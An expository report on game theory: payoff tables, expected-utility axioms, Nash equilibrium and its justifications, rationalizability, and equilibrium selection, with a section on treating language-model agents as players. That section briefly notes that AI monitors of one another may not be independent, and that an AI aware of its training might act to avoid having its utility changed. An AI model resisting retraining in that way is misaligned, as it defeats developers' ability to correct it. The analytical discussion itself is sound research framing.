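# Game-theoretic foundations for analyzing interacting artificial agents

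## What a game is and what the theory assumes of its players

Game theory is the study of games, which the economist Eric van Damme defines as mathematical models of situations in which several decision-makers, each with its own objectives, jointly determine the outcome. Chess and poker are games in this sense, and so are auctions, price wars, arms races and the choice of a route to work. Economists built much of the theory with markets in mind, but researchers now also apply it to software agents, because programs bid, trade and negotiate with one another.

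Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, used Robinson Crusoe to explain why situations with several decision-makers need a theory of their own. Alone on the island, Crusoe controls everything his welfare depends on except things like the weather, which he can handle with statistics. He therefore faces a maximum problem, though it may be hard. If he has a trading partner, each of them tries to maximize a quantity that depends partly on the other's choice. Neither can handle that choice the way Crusoe handles the weather, because each is reasoning partly about the other. They called the result "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems".

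### History

According to *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem*, the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, have a solution. He and the economist Oskar Morgenstern then wrote the 1944 book. In the interview *Challenges and opportunities facing game theory and control*, the control theorist Tamer Başar dates the start of the field to the book's publication.

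The book relied on coalitions to analyze games with more than two players. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proved, without using coalitions, that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others.

In the 1960s and 1970s, Reinhard Selten found a way to rule out equilibria that depend on empty threats, and John Harsanyi worked out how to analyze games whose players lack information about one another. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* credited both advances when the two men shared the 1994 economics prize with Nash. Robert Aumann, a 2005 laureate, studied games repeated over a long time and games whose players act on shared signals.

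Many computer scientists took up game theory in the late 1990s, when the internet created games with thousands of players. They asked how long it takes to find an equilibrium. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) looks back on three decades of this work and the computational drawbacks it revealed in the Nash equilibrium.

### The payoff table and four games

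*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gives the definition that is still standard. A finite game has a set of players, each with a finite set of pure strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of one pure strategy per player. A strategy is a plan that covers every situation the player may face. When all players move once and at the same time, a pure strategy is an action.

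A two-player game can be written as a table, called the normal form or strategic form. One player picks the row, the other picks the column, and each cell lists both payoffs, with the row player's first. The alternative is the extensive form, a tree that shows who moves when. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* also distinguishes cooperative theory, where players can make binding agreements before play, from non-cooperative theory, where nobody can enforce a choice of strategy. Players in a non-cooperative game may still make promises, but their own payoffs are their only reason to keep them.

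This report uses four small games as examples throughout. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects each choose either to cooperate with the other by staying silent or to defect by informing on them.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Against a defector, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. One strategy dominates another if it gives the player a strictly higher payoff whatever the others do, and weakly dominates it if it never does worse and sometimes does better. Defecting therefore dominates cooperating. A player with a dominant strategy can choose it without assuming anything about its opponent. Both players can reason correctly in this way and still get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

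The Stag Hunt has no dominant strategy. A stag takes two hunters, while either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here a hunter needs a belief about what the other will do. If it thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p and hunting hare has a payoff of 3, so stag is better when p is above 3/4. A best response is a strategy that gives the highest expected payoff against given strategies or beliefs. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter's best response is to copy the other once it is confident enough of what the other will do.

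Chicken reverses this. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare or yield.

| Chicken | Dare | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Yield | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

If the other driver dares with probability q, the expected payoff is 7(1 − q) for daring and 2q + 6(1 − q) for yielding, so daring is better when q is below 1/3. Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does and would rather be the one who dares.

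In Matching Pennies each player shows a coin. The row player wins if the coins match and the column player wins if they differ.

| Matching Pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In matching pennies, any predictable choice loses to an opponent who predicts it, and even a bias toward one side can be exploited. If the row player shows heads 60% of the time, a column player who knows this shows tails every time and earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round. If the row player shows heads 50% of the time, the column player's average payoff is zero whatever they show. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and its payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so against an opponent whose strategy is fixed, some pure strategy always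 does at least as well as any mixture. The reason to mix is to keep the opponent from predicting and exploiting one's choice.

A mixture of actions can also dominate an action that no single action dominates. Suppose one action yields 4 against one of the opponent's two moves and 0 against the other, a second does the reverse, and a third always yields 1. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but a coin toss between them does, because its expected payoff is 2 whichever move the opponent makes.

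Nash noted that dominance can spread from player to player. If the column hunter's payoff for hare rises from 3 to 5, hare dominates stag for that hunter. The row hunter's payoffs are unchanged, and it still prefers a shared stag to a hare. But if it knows the column hunter's new payoffs and trusts that hunter not to pick a dominated strategy, it can rule out the stag column and hunt hare as well. This reasoning rests on two assumptions about what the other player wants and how it chooses, neither of which was needed in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

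### What the numbers measure

The threshold of 3/4 in the Stag Hunt depends on the sizes of the payoffs, not only their order. If the 4 is changed to 100, the hunter still ranks the outcomes the same way, but it should now go for the stag whenever p is above 3%. Payoffs must therefore represent how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another, and the theory needs an account of where those strengths come from.

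Von Neumann and Morgenstern got it from choices among lotteries, that is, gambles with known probabilities. Their own list ran to eight conditions. The modern version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out, has four axioms about a player's preferences over lotteries A, B and C:

- Completeness: for any A and B, the player likes A at least as much as B, or B at least as much as A, or both (it is then indifferent).
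- Transitivity: if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in its ranking, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: if it likes B at least as much as A, then for any C and any p, it likes "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as much as "A with probability p, otherwise C".

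The theorem is that a player's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, a number for each outcome, such that the player always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The continuity axiom provides a way to measure these utilities. Suppose hunting stag alone and catching nothing has utility 0, and sharing a stag has utility 4. A hare then has utility 3 exactly if the hunter is indifferent between a certain hare and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of sharing a stag and a 1/4 chance of nothing. The 3/4 threshold computed earlier therefore follows directly from what a payoff of 3 means on this scale.

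The function is unique only up to a positive linear transformation, so all of a player's payoffs can be multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant without changing the preferences they represent. If we double the row player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma and add 10, defecting still gives the higher payoff, 20 rather than 16 if the other player cooperates and 12 rather than 10 if the other player defects. Because each player's scale can be changed independently, the theorem gives no basis for comparing payoffs between players. The table alone doesn't show that 3, 3 is better in total than 5, 0, because adding the two payoffs requires a further assumption about how one player's units compare with the other's.

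The theorem also does not require players to be selfish. If the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs are in dollars and each suspect cares only about the total the two of them take home, the utilities become 6 each if both cooperate, 5 each if one defects, and 2 each if both defect. Cooperating now dominates. These suspects are playing a different game, so they are not counterexamples to the analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The theorem does not require players to be wise either. Someone whose sole aim is to own as many bottle caps as possible can satisfy every axiom, and so can someone with ridiculous beliefs.

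The usual argument for the transitivity axiom is the money pump. Suppose a player holds A, likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C. It will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. It ends up where it started with less money, having agreed to every step. Completeness is harder to defend, because it requires a player to be able to rank any two outcomes, such as two more people learning to read and two more people reaching sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that completeness is doubtful, and thought that a theory without it would need a list of numbers for each outcome instead of one. Continuity implies that a player would accept a small enough risk of death for $10. This looks absurd to some people, but they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

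Independence has the best-known counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In one version, a ticket is drawn from 100. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 for $2,400 and one for nothing. Many take the certain $2,400. They then choose between a gamble with 34 tickets for $2,400 and one with 33 tickets for $2,500, where the remaining tickets pay nothing. Many of the same people choose the gamble for $2,500. If the utility of $0 is set at 0, the first choice implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both.

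One can defend the axiom by treating winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed $2,400 as a separate outcome from simply winning nothing, because it feels worse. This redescription seems fair to the people involved, but an analyst who can redescribe outcomes freely can make almost any behaviour look consistent, and the theory then predicts very little.

A second gap, which matters more for games, is that the theorem covers lotteries with known probabilities, but no player is given a probability for what its opponent will do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that statistical assumptions could describe a rational opponent. The later practice of giving each player a probability for the others' actions, as in the Stag Hunt calculation above, fits better with the work of Leonard Savage, who in 1954 derived both a utility function and subjective probabilities from a player's preferences.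 Savage's axioms ensure that these probabilities are coherent, but not that they are accurate.

### What the theory assumes

Most of the results in the following sections rest on some or all of five assumptions.

- Players have consistent preferences. They satisfy the axioms, and the payoffs stay the same while the game goes on.
- Each player chooses a best response to what it believes about the others.
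- Those beliefs are correct, so that what each player expects of the others is what they do.
- The game is common knowledge. Everyone knows the players, strategies and payoffs, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.
- Computation is free and unlimited.

Different games depend on different assumptions. Consistent preferences and best response are enough to determine the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters with wrong beliefs about each other can each play a best response to those beliefs and still fail to meet, with one waiting for the stag while the other chases hares. The last assumption hides a practical difficulty that is clear in chess. With a rule that ends every match, chess is a finite game by Nash's definition and has a payoff table, but the table is too large for anyone ever to write out.

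Von Neumann and Morgenstern openly assumed that players are fully informed about the physical facts of their situation and can carry out every calculation those facts allow. They did not examine this assumption further because they considered the subject too large to treat along with everything else. But they argued that a theory of rational behaviour has to tell a player what to do when others behave irrationally, and that a solution is suspect if those who depart from it profit at the expense of those who follow it. Nash's equilibrium does not generally meet this requirement, since it protects a player only while the others keep to their equilibrium strategies.

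### Who the player is when the agent is artificial

These definitions don't require players to be human. Nash wrote of "players, or positions", and von Neumann and Morgenstern let Crusoe stand for any economy under "a single will". A firm or a program can also be a player. With a language model, there are at least three candidates for the player: the model itself, meaning the set of trained weights; a single running copy, with its own instructions and record of the conversation; and the operator, meaning the person or company that put the copy to work.

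Suppose two rival shops each use a copy of the same model to set prices. If the question is which instructions the shops will write, or whether one of them will switch to another model, the shops are the players and the model is part of their equipment. If the instructions are fixed and the question is what prices will result, the two copies are better treated as the players. Treating the model itself as the player gives the strangest game, because one player then occupies both positions. If the copies receive the same input and respond identically, a Prisoner's Dilemma between them can end only with both cooperating and getting 3 each, or both defecting and getting 1 each. Neither copy can get the 5 for defecting while the other cooperates, so the usual argument that defecting earns 5 rather than 3 does not apply.

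Real cases fall between identical copies and strangers. Some safety proposals have AI models monitor each other and rely on the models being independent. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes the open problem of what "independent" must mean for this to work.

After choosing the player, an analyst must also choose its payoffs, and there are several options. One is the training reward, the score that developers used to adjust the model's weights. It is an actual number, but usually nobody computes it once the model is in use, and the model may not rank new outcomes as the score would. Another is the prompted goal, such as "maximize this month's profit", which at least concerns the task at hand. It ranks outcomes but usually does not specify an attitude to risk. For example, the shop's instructions probably do not settle whether a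 certain profit of 3 is as good as a 3/4 chance of 4.

A utility inferred from the agent's own choices comes closest to the utility in the theorem, because von Neumann and Morgenstern defined utility through choices among lotteries. It exists only if the choices satisfy the axioms, and a later section reports tests of whether language models' choices do. As in the Allais case, an analyst can also redescribe the outcomes to make apparent violations fit the axioms. An inferred utility is worth using when the analyst fixes the list of outcomes in advance and the utility then predicts choices that were not used to fit it.

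Whichever of these an analyst picks, the payoffs may change. UK AISI points out that developers can modify an AI's utility function in response to what the AI has done, for example through reinforcement learning, and that most of the economic literature has no counterpart to this. An AI that knows it is being trained might choose its actions partly to avoid the change. A fixed payoff table cannot represent that, so the analyst has to model a larger game in which the developer is a player and retraining is a move.

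## Nash equilibrium and the beliefs that would justify it

In the Stag Hunt and in Chicken, a player's best choice depends on what it expects the other player to do, so the theory needs an account of those expectations. Nash equilibrium, the standard account, is demanding because it requires the expectations to be correct. A weaker account assumes only that players are rational and know this about each other.

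### What rationality alone implies

A fact is mutual knowledge when every player knows it. Suppose two hunters each read in a private letter that the stag has left the forest, and neither knows that the other knows. The fact is then mutual knowledge but not common knowledge. If a messenger instead tells them both together, it becomes common knowledge. Formally, if K(E) is the event that everyone knows E, then E is common knowledge when K(E), K(K(E)), K(K(K(E))) and so on all hold. "Know" here usually means "assign probability 1 to".

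Now suppose that the payoffs and the players' rationality are common knowledge, where a rational player is one that chooses a best response to some belief about the others. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, worked out what follows, and used this game as an illustration:

| Bernheim's game | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 | 0, 1 |
| a2 | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 0, 1 |
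| a3 | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 | 0, 1 |
| a4 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 | 10, −1 |

Against the four rows, b4 earns the column player 1, 1, 1 and −1. A coin toss between b1 and b3 earns 3.5, 2, 3.5 and 0, so it dominates b4, and a rational column player never chooses b4. A row player who knows this can delete the last column. a4 then always earns 0 and a2 always earns more, so a4 can be deleted too. Every remaining strategy is a best response to some remaining strategy of the other player, so this process, called iterated deletion of dominated strategies, stops. Each round requires one more layer of knowledge. Deleting b4 requires the column player to be rational, and deleting a4 also requires the row player to know that. Common knowledge of rationality covers any number of rounds, though Bernheim doubted that real people check many layers.

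Bernheim and Pearce independently called the strategies that survive this kind of reasoning rationalizable (Pearce 1984, *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*). A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to a belief about the others that gives weight only to strategies which are themselves best responses to beliefs of the same kind. The row player can choose a1 because it expects b3, and it can expect b3 because it thinks the column player expects a3. The column player could expect a3 if it thought the row player expected b1, and the row player could expect b1 if it thought the column player expected a1. This chain returns to a1, so all four strategies in it (a1, b3, a3 and b1) are rationalizable.

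The game's only Nash equilibrium is a2 with b2, which pays 3 each. Bernheim pointed out that if both players stick to their first and third strategies and are equally likely to outguess each other, they average 3.5 each, more than the equilibrium pays. But a player who thought the opponent equally likely to choose either of those strategies would earn 5 by switching to the second.

With two players, rationalizability and iterated deletion keep exactly the same strategies. With three or more they can differ, because Bernheim required each player to treat the others' choices as independent, which rules out some beliefs. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, argue against this requirement. A third player whose payoff depends on how two strangers play a Stag Hunt may not know whether hunters in general tend to play safe. Seeing one stranger choose the hare would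 then make the third player more confident that the other did too, so its beliefs about their choices are correlated even though neither stranger influences the other.

Deleting weakly dominated strategies as well would exclude more, but the strategies that remain can then depend on the order of deletion. In one of Hillas and Kohlberg's games, deleting two weakly dominated strategies together eventually leaves each player with one strategy, while deleting only one of them first leaves each player with two.

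Rationalizability excludes no action in Chicken or Matching Pennies. In Chicken, a driver can dare because it expects the other to yield, and it can expect this because it thinks the other expects it to dare. If the other driver reasons the same way, they crash, though neither has made a logical error. In Matching Pennies, the row player shows heads if it expects heads, the column player shows heads if it expects tails, the row player shows tails if it expects tails, and the column player shows tails if it expects heads, which completes the loop.

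### The definition, and mixing in Chicken

Nash started from the other end. In Hillas and Kohlberg's description, one supposes that there is an established way of playing the game and asks what it must be like for players who know it to have no reason to depart from it. A strategy profile s* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every strategy sᵢ that player could use,

uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*),

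where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff and s₋ᵢ* stands for the equilibrium strategies of everyone else. Only one player deviates at a time in this test. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though both suspects would gain by changing together. The Stag Hunt has an equilibrium in which both hunt stag and another in which both hunt hare. Chicken has one in which the row driver dares and the column driver yields, and one with the roles reversed. In Matching Pennies no cell of the table is an equilibrium, because one of the players always wishes it had shown the other side.

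To find equilibria in mixed strategies, Nash used the fact that a mixed strategy's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of its pure strategies. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when every pure strategy that a player uses with positive probability gives the highest expected payoff available against the other players' strategies. The pure strategies that a player mixes must therefore have equal expected payoffs. In Chicken, a driver is willing to mix only if daring and yielding have the same expected payoff, which happens when the other driver's probability q of daring equals the threshold of 1/3 found earlier. The game is symmetric, so it has a third equilibrium in which each driver dares with probability 1/3. Each driver's expected payoff is then 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine.

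In the mixed equilibrium, each driver's probability of daring depends only on the other driver's payoffs. Suppose the row driver's payoff for daring against a yielder rises from 7 to 9. The column driver must now dare with probability 3/5 to keep the row driver indifferent between daring and yielding. The row driver still dares with probability 1/3, because the column driver's payoffs haven't changed. The higher payoff for daring therefore reduces the row driver's expected payoff to 3.6.

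Both drivers must be indifferent between their actions to be willing to mix, but neither needs to be trying to make the other indifferent. A driver whose opponent dares a third of the time gets 14/3 whatever it does, so it has no positive reason to dare with probability 1/3 itself. Many theorists now avoid this problem by assuming that each driver makes a definite choice, without randomizing, and interpreting the 1/3 as a measure of the other driver's uncertainty about that choice. This uncertainty may come from small payoff differences that only the chooser can see.

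### Why every finite game has an equilibrium

Nash's theorem depends on letting players mix. His 1951 proof goes as follows.

1. Treat each strategy profile as a point in space. In Chicken a profile is a pair of probabilities of daring, so the profiles fill a square. In any finite game they fill a closed, bounded region that is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.
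2. Define a rule that moves each point. For each of a player's actions, compute the gain: how much more the player would earn from that action than from its current mixture, or zero if it would earn no more. The action's new probability is its old probability plus its gain, divided by 1 plus the sum of all that player's gains. If both drivers dare with probability 1/2, daring pays 3.5, yielding pays 4 and the mixture pays 3.75. Yielding has a gain of 0.25 and daring has none, so the new probability of daring is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4.
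3. Apply Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The rule is continuous, so nearby points move to nearby points. By Brouwer's theorem, any continuous rule that sends a region of this kind into itself leaves at least one point where it was. In one dimension this is easy to see, because a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side has to meet the diagonal.
4. Show that a point which doesn't move is an equilibrium. Of the actions a player uses, at least one earns no more than the mixture, because the numbers in an average cannot all exceed it. That action has a gain of zero, so the rule adds nothing to its probability and then divides by 1 plus the sum of the gains. If its probability stays the same, the sum must be zero. No action then offers the player any gain. This holds for every player, so the profile is an equilibrium.

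A simpler rule would move each player straight to its best response, but Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous rule, and best responses can change abruptly. In Chicken, for example, the best response switches from daring to yielding as q passes 1/3. Nash's 1950 proof instead used Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to rules that can assign a whole set of points. Neither proof gives a practical method for finding an equilibrium.

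An equilibrium may not exist when strategy sets are infinite. If two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, there is no equilibrium, because a player can always do better by going higher. The same is true if they can name any number below 5, but if 5 itself is allowed, both naming 5 is an equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg list two theorems that guarantee an equilibrium in certain infinite games. Fan and Glicksberg showed in 1952 that a mixed equilibrium exists if payoffs are continuous and strategy sets are compact, which for sets of numbers means bounded and including their endpoints. Debreu showed in the same year that an equilibrium exists without mixing if the strategy sets are also convex and each player's payoff has no separate peaks as that player's strategy varies. Matching Pennies without mixing fails the convexity condition because there are no strategies between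 heads and tails. Nash's theorem therefore doesn't cover players that can't randomize.

### Agreement before play

The existence of an equilibrium does not give players a reason to play it. Game theorists have offered four main reasons to play one, and each depends on a premise that can fail.

One justification for Nash equilibrium is that it is a self-enforcing agreement. Suppose the players agree on a strategy profile before the game, but nothing binds them to it. A player who expects the others to keep the agreement will keep it only if their own part is a best response, so the agreements that hold are Nash equilibria. An agreement between two suspects to stay silent is not self-enforcing, because a suspect who expects the other to stay silent does better by informing.

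The weakest premise is that agreeing gives the players grounds to expect compliance. *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (Aumann, 1990) challenged it with a variant of the Stag Hunt. Suppose that a hare hunter gets 3.5 when the other hunts stag and 3 when both hunt hare. Hunting stag together still yields 4 and is still an equilibrium. But each hunter now wants the other to hunt stag whatever it plans to do itself, so even a hunter who has already decided to hunt hare would agree to hunt stag. The agreement therefore "conveys no information about what the players will do", as Aumann put it, quoted in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000). The economists Farrell and Rabin suspected that talk would produce the efficient outcome anyway.

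*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports experiments on two-player coordination games. Without communication, play converged on an equilibrium that was worse for both players. Communication moved play toward the better equilibrium, but agreements were fragile when players strictly preferred that their opponent make a particular choice, as Aumann had argued. No experiment can complete the argument that negotiation justifies equilibrium play, because, as Bernheim noted, the negotiation is presumably also a game whose outcome needs explaining.

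### Deduction by rational players

*The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, a Nobel seminar (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), discusses the two interpretations of equilibrium that Nash gave in his doctoral thesis. One concerns rational players who know the whole game and play it once. Suppose a theory of rational play specifies one strategy for each player, and all players know these strategies and expect the others to follow them. Each player will then follow its own strategy only if that strategy is a best response to the others, so the strategies the theory specifies must form a Nash equilibrium.

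The weakest premise here is that the players have such a theory, with a single recommendation that each expects the others to follow. Rationality doesn't provide that recommendation, since every strategy in Chicken is rationalizable, and a game with several equilibria has several candidates. Aumann and Brandenburger worked out what the players would have to know in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995).

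The simplest result is that the players' actions form a Nash equilibrium if each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do. Nothing has to be common knowledge, and no player has to believe that the others are rational.

Usually a player has only a conjecture, meaning a probability distribution over what the others will do. For a game with two players, Aumann and Brandenburger proved that the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if three things are mutual knowledge:

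- both players' payoff functions;
- the rationality of both players;
- both players' conjectures.

The proof starts with the column player, who knows the row player's payoffs and conjecture and knows that the row player is rational. Any action the column player thinks the row player might choose must therefore be a best response to the row player's conjecture. The same argument holds with the players swapped. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best responses to the other, so the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

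Chicken shows how the conditions exclude other beliefs. Suppose the row driver thinks the column driver will dare with probability 1/2. Yielding then gives the row driver an expected payoff of 4, and daring gives it 3.5. A column driver who knows all this is certain that the row driver will yield, and so dares. But the row driver knows the column driver's conjecture and can work this out, so it should expect the column driver to dare with probability 1, not 1/2. No such contradiction arises if each driver thinks the other will dare with probability 1/3. These conjectures form an equilibrium, but the drivers' actions need not, because daring is rational for each driver and both may dare and crash.

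With three or more players, two players may have different conjectures about a third, so that no single mixed strategy represents what the others expect of it. A player may also think that the others' actions are correlated, whereas players in a Nash equilibrium mix independently. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore needed stronger conditions. Payoffs and rationality still need to be only mutually known, but the conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must have a common prior that gives positive probability to these conditions holding together. Players have a common prior if every difference between their probabilities comes from a difference in their information. Under these conditions, all the others share one conjecture about each player, and the shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. The agreement follows from Aumann's 1976 theorem that people with a common prior cannot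 assign different probabilities to an event if those probabilities are common knowledge.

To show that both extra conditions matter, Aumann and Brandenburger let two people play Matching Pennies while a third chooses between a sure 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. In the only Nash equilibrium, the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and the third player takes the sure 2. Now suppose the third player thinks each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, but that the two will match with probability 3/4. The bet is then worth 2.25, so the player takes it. All three players are rational and agree about each coin separately, yet their conjectures are not an equilibrium. This can happen if the conjectures are common knowledge but the players have no common prior, or if they have a common prior but know the conjectures only to some finite level,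 however high.

In practice, the hardest condition to meet is knowing what the others believe. Aumann and Brandenburger suggested that a car buyer may know the customer statistics from which the salesman forms his expectations, but they did not want to make too much of the example. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident. The theorem is a limited defence of the deductive argument, however, because it assumes the knowledge of what other players think that the deduction was supposed to produce.

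### Populations and learning

The other interpretation in Nash's thesis, which he called mass action, assumes much less about the players. The players in each round are drawn at random from large populations, one for each position in the game. Individuals need not know the whole game. They see how often others use each strategy and choose whatever does best against those frequencies. If the frequencies are stable, they form a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, a third of the drivers could always dare and the rest always yield, with no individual choosing at random. If 40% dared, yielding would have a payoff of 4.4 and daring 4.2, so some of the daring drivers would have a reason to switch. In 1973, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price replaced choice with natural selection, so that individuals inherit their strategies and selection eliminates those with lower payoffs.

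The weakest premise is stability, because Nash assumed that the frequencies had settled and did not show that they would. The argument also depends on random matching. A driver who keeps meeting the same opponent might dare today to make that opponent yield tomorrow, so one round of Chicken can no longer be analyzed on its own.

The argument from learning supposes that players meet repeatedly, forecast each other's behaviour from the past, and choose a best response to the forecast in each round. If play settles and the forecasts come to match it, every player is making a best response to what the others actually do, which is a Nash equilibrium. The weakest premise is that play settles. The simplest learning rule is to choose a best response to the opponent's last move. In Chicken, two drivers who follow this rule and both start by daring will both yield next, then both dare again, and alternate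 forever. Bernheim proved that in finite games players who follow this rule eventually use only rationalizable strategies, but in Chicken every strategy is rationalizable. Other learning rules do better in some games.

Bernheim also objected to explaining equilibrium by repetition. If the players know that they will meet again, the rounds together form one large game, and a rational player will consider how its current choice affects later rounds. If they don't know, nothing connects one round to the next. His objection applies to fully rational players, but not to players who adjust to the past without looking ahead.

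## Choosing among several equilibria

The Stag Hunt has three equilibria: both hunters hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability 3/4. A hunter can't use the theory to decide what to hunt, because hunting stag is part of one equilibrium and hunting hare is part of another. An observer can't use it to predict what the hunters will do either. The mixed equilibrium gives every outcome some probability, including a 3/8 chance that one hunter hunts stag while the other hunts hare, so no single outcome would count against the theory.

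Two players who each resolve to play "an equilibrium" can still fail to reach one, because an equilibrium is a property of a pair of strategies and each player chooses only one of them. If the row hunter plays its part in the stag equilibrium and the column hunter its part in the hare equilibrium, they get 0 and 3. In Chicken, two drivers who each play their part in the equilibrium they prefer will crash.

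Economists who study competitive markets can mostly ignore this problem. Mailath (1998) explains that a market's equilibria almost always share properties such as efficiency, but the equilibria of a game often differ dramatically. Game theorists have proposed many stricter definitions of equilibrium to shorten the list, but these don't help in the stag hunt. Both players hunting stag and both hunting hare are strict equilibria, meaning that a player who deviates alone does strictly worse. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993), van Damme and Carlsson pointed out that strict equilibria satisfy even the most demanding of these definitions.

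### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In a 1988 book, Harsanyi and Selten proposed two ways to rank equilibria. One is payoff dominance, which ranks one equilibrium above another if every player gets more in it. In the Stag Hunt, the equilibrium where both players hunt stag payoff-dominates the one where both hunt hare, because each hunter gets 4 rather than 3.

The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses each player would incur by deviating alone. At the stag equilibrium, a hunter who switches to hare loses 4 − 3 = 1, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. At the hare equilibrium, a hunter who switches to stag loses 3 − 0 = 3, so the product is 3 × 3 = 9, and hare is risk-dominant. Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten would multiply both products by ten, so the ranking doesn't depend on the scale chosen for either player.

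In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is also the best response to an opponent who is equally likely to choose stag or hare. Against that opponent, hare is better because it yields 3, while stag yields 2 on average. Stag is better only if the opponent chooses it with probability greater than 3/4.

Harsanyi and Selten derived risk dominance by imagining an outside observer who does not know how confident each hunter is that the other will hunt stag, and so treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A hunter hunts stag only if this confidence is above 3/4, so the observer gives each hunter a 1/4 probability of hunting stag. If the hunters start from the observer's prediction, stag has an expected payoff of 4 × 1/4 = 1 and hare has a payoff of 3, so both hunt hare. Van Damme and Carlsson find this derivation somewhat ad hoc because it assumes the uncertainty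 that produces the result.

When the two criteria disagree, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, so their theory selects stag. One argument for this is that the hunters know they would talk each other into hunting stag if they could speak, so they can reach the same conclusion without speaking. van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming that the pair reasons as a unit. They ask whether you would accept a bet that wins you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but you would have to be more than 90% sure that the stranger would accept to expect a gain. Charness quotes Harsanyi as later writing, in 1995, that Aumann's argument about promises had convinced him to use only risk dominance.

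Neither criterion selects an equilibrium in Chicken. Each driver prefers a different one, and the product of the losses is 1 × 2 = 2 in both.

### Focal points

People often manage to coordinate without any such calculation. Schelling (1980, first published 1960) posed a series of coordination puzzles to what he called an unscientific sample. When respondents were asked to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching a partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two people picked at random from that group would match about 75% of the time. When respondents were told to meet someone in New York without having arranged where or when, a majority chose Grand Central Station and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling called such solutions focal points, meaning options that each player expects the other to expect them to choose.

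Focal points can work even when the players' interests conflict. In one puzzle, three people each had to write the letters A, B and C in some order. If all three orders matched, the person whose letter came first got $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Nine of the 12 people assigned A chose alphabetical order, as did 10 of the 12 assigned B and 14 of the 16 assigned C, who stood to gain least from it. At those rates, three strangers would all match about 55% of the time, compared with 1 time in 36 if they chose at random. The effect was weaker in a two-player game where matching on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and matching on tails paid the reverse. About 70% of the people in each role chose heads, so two players would match only about 58% of the time.

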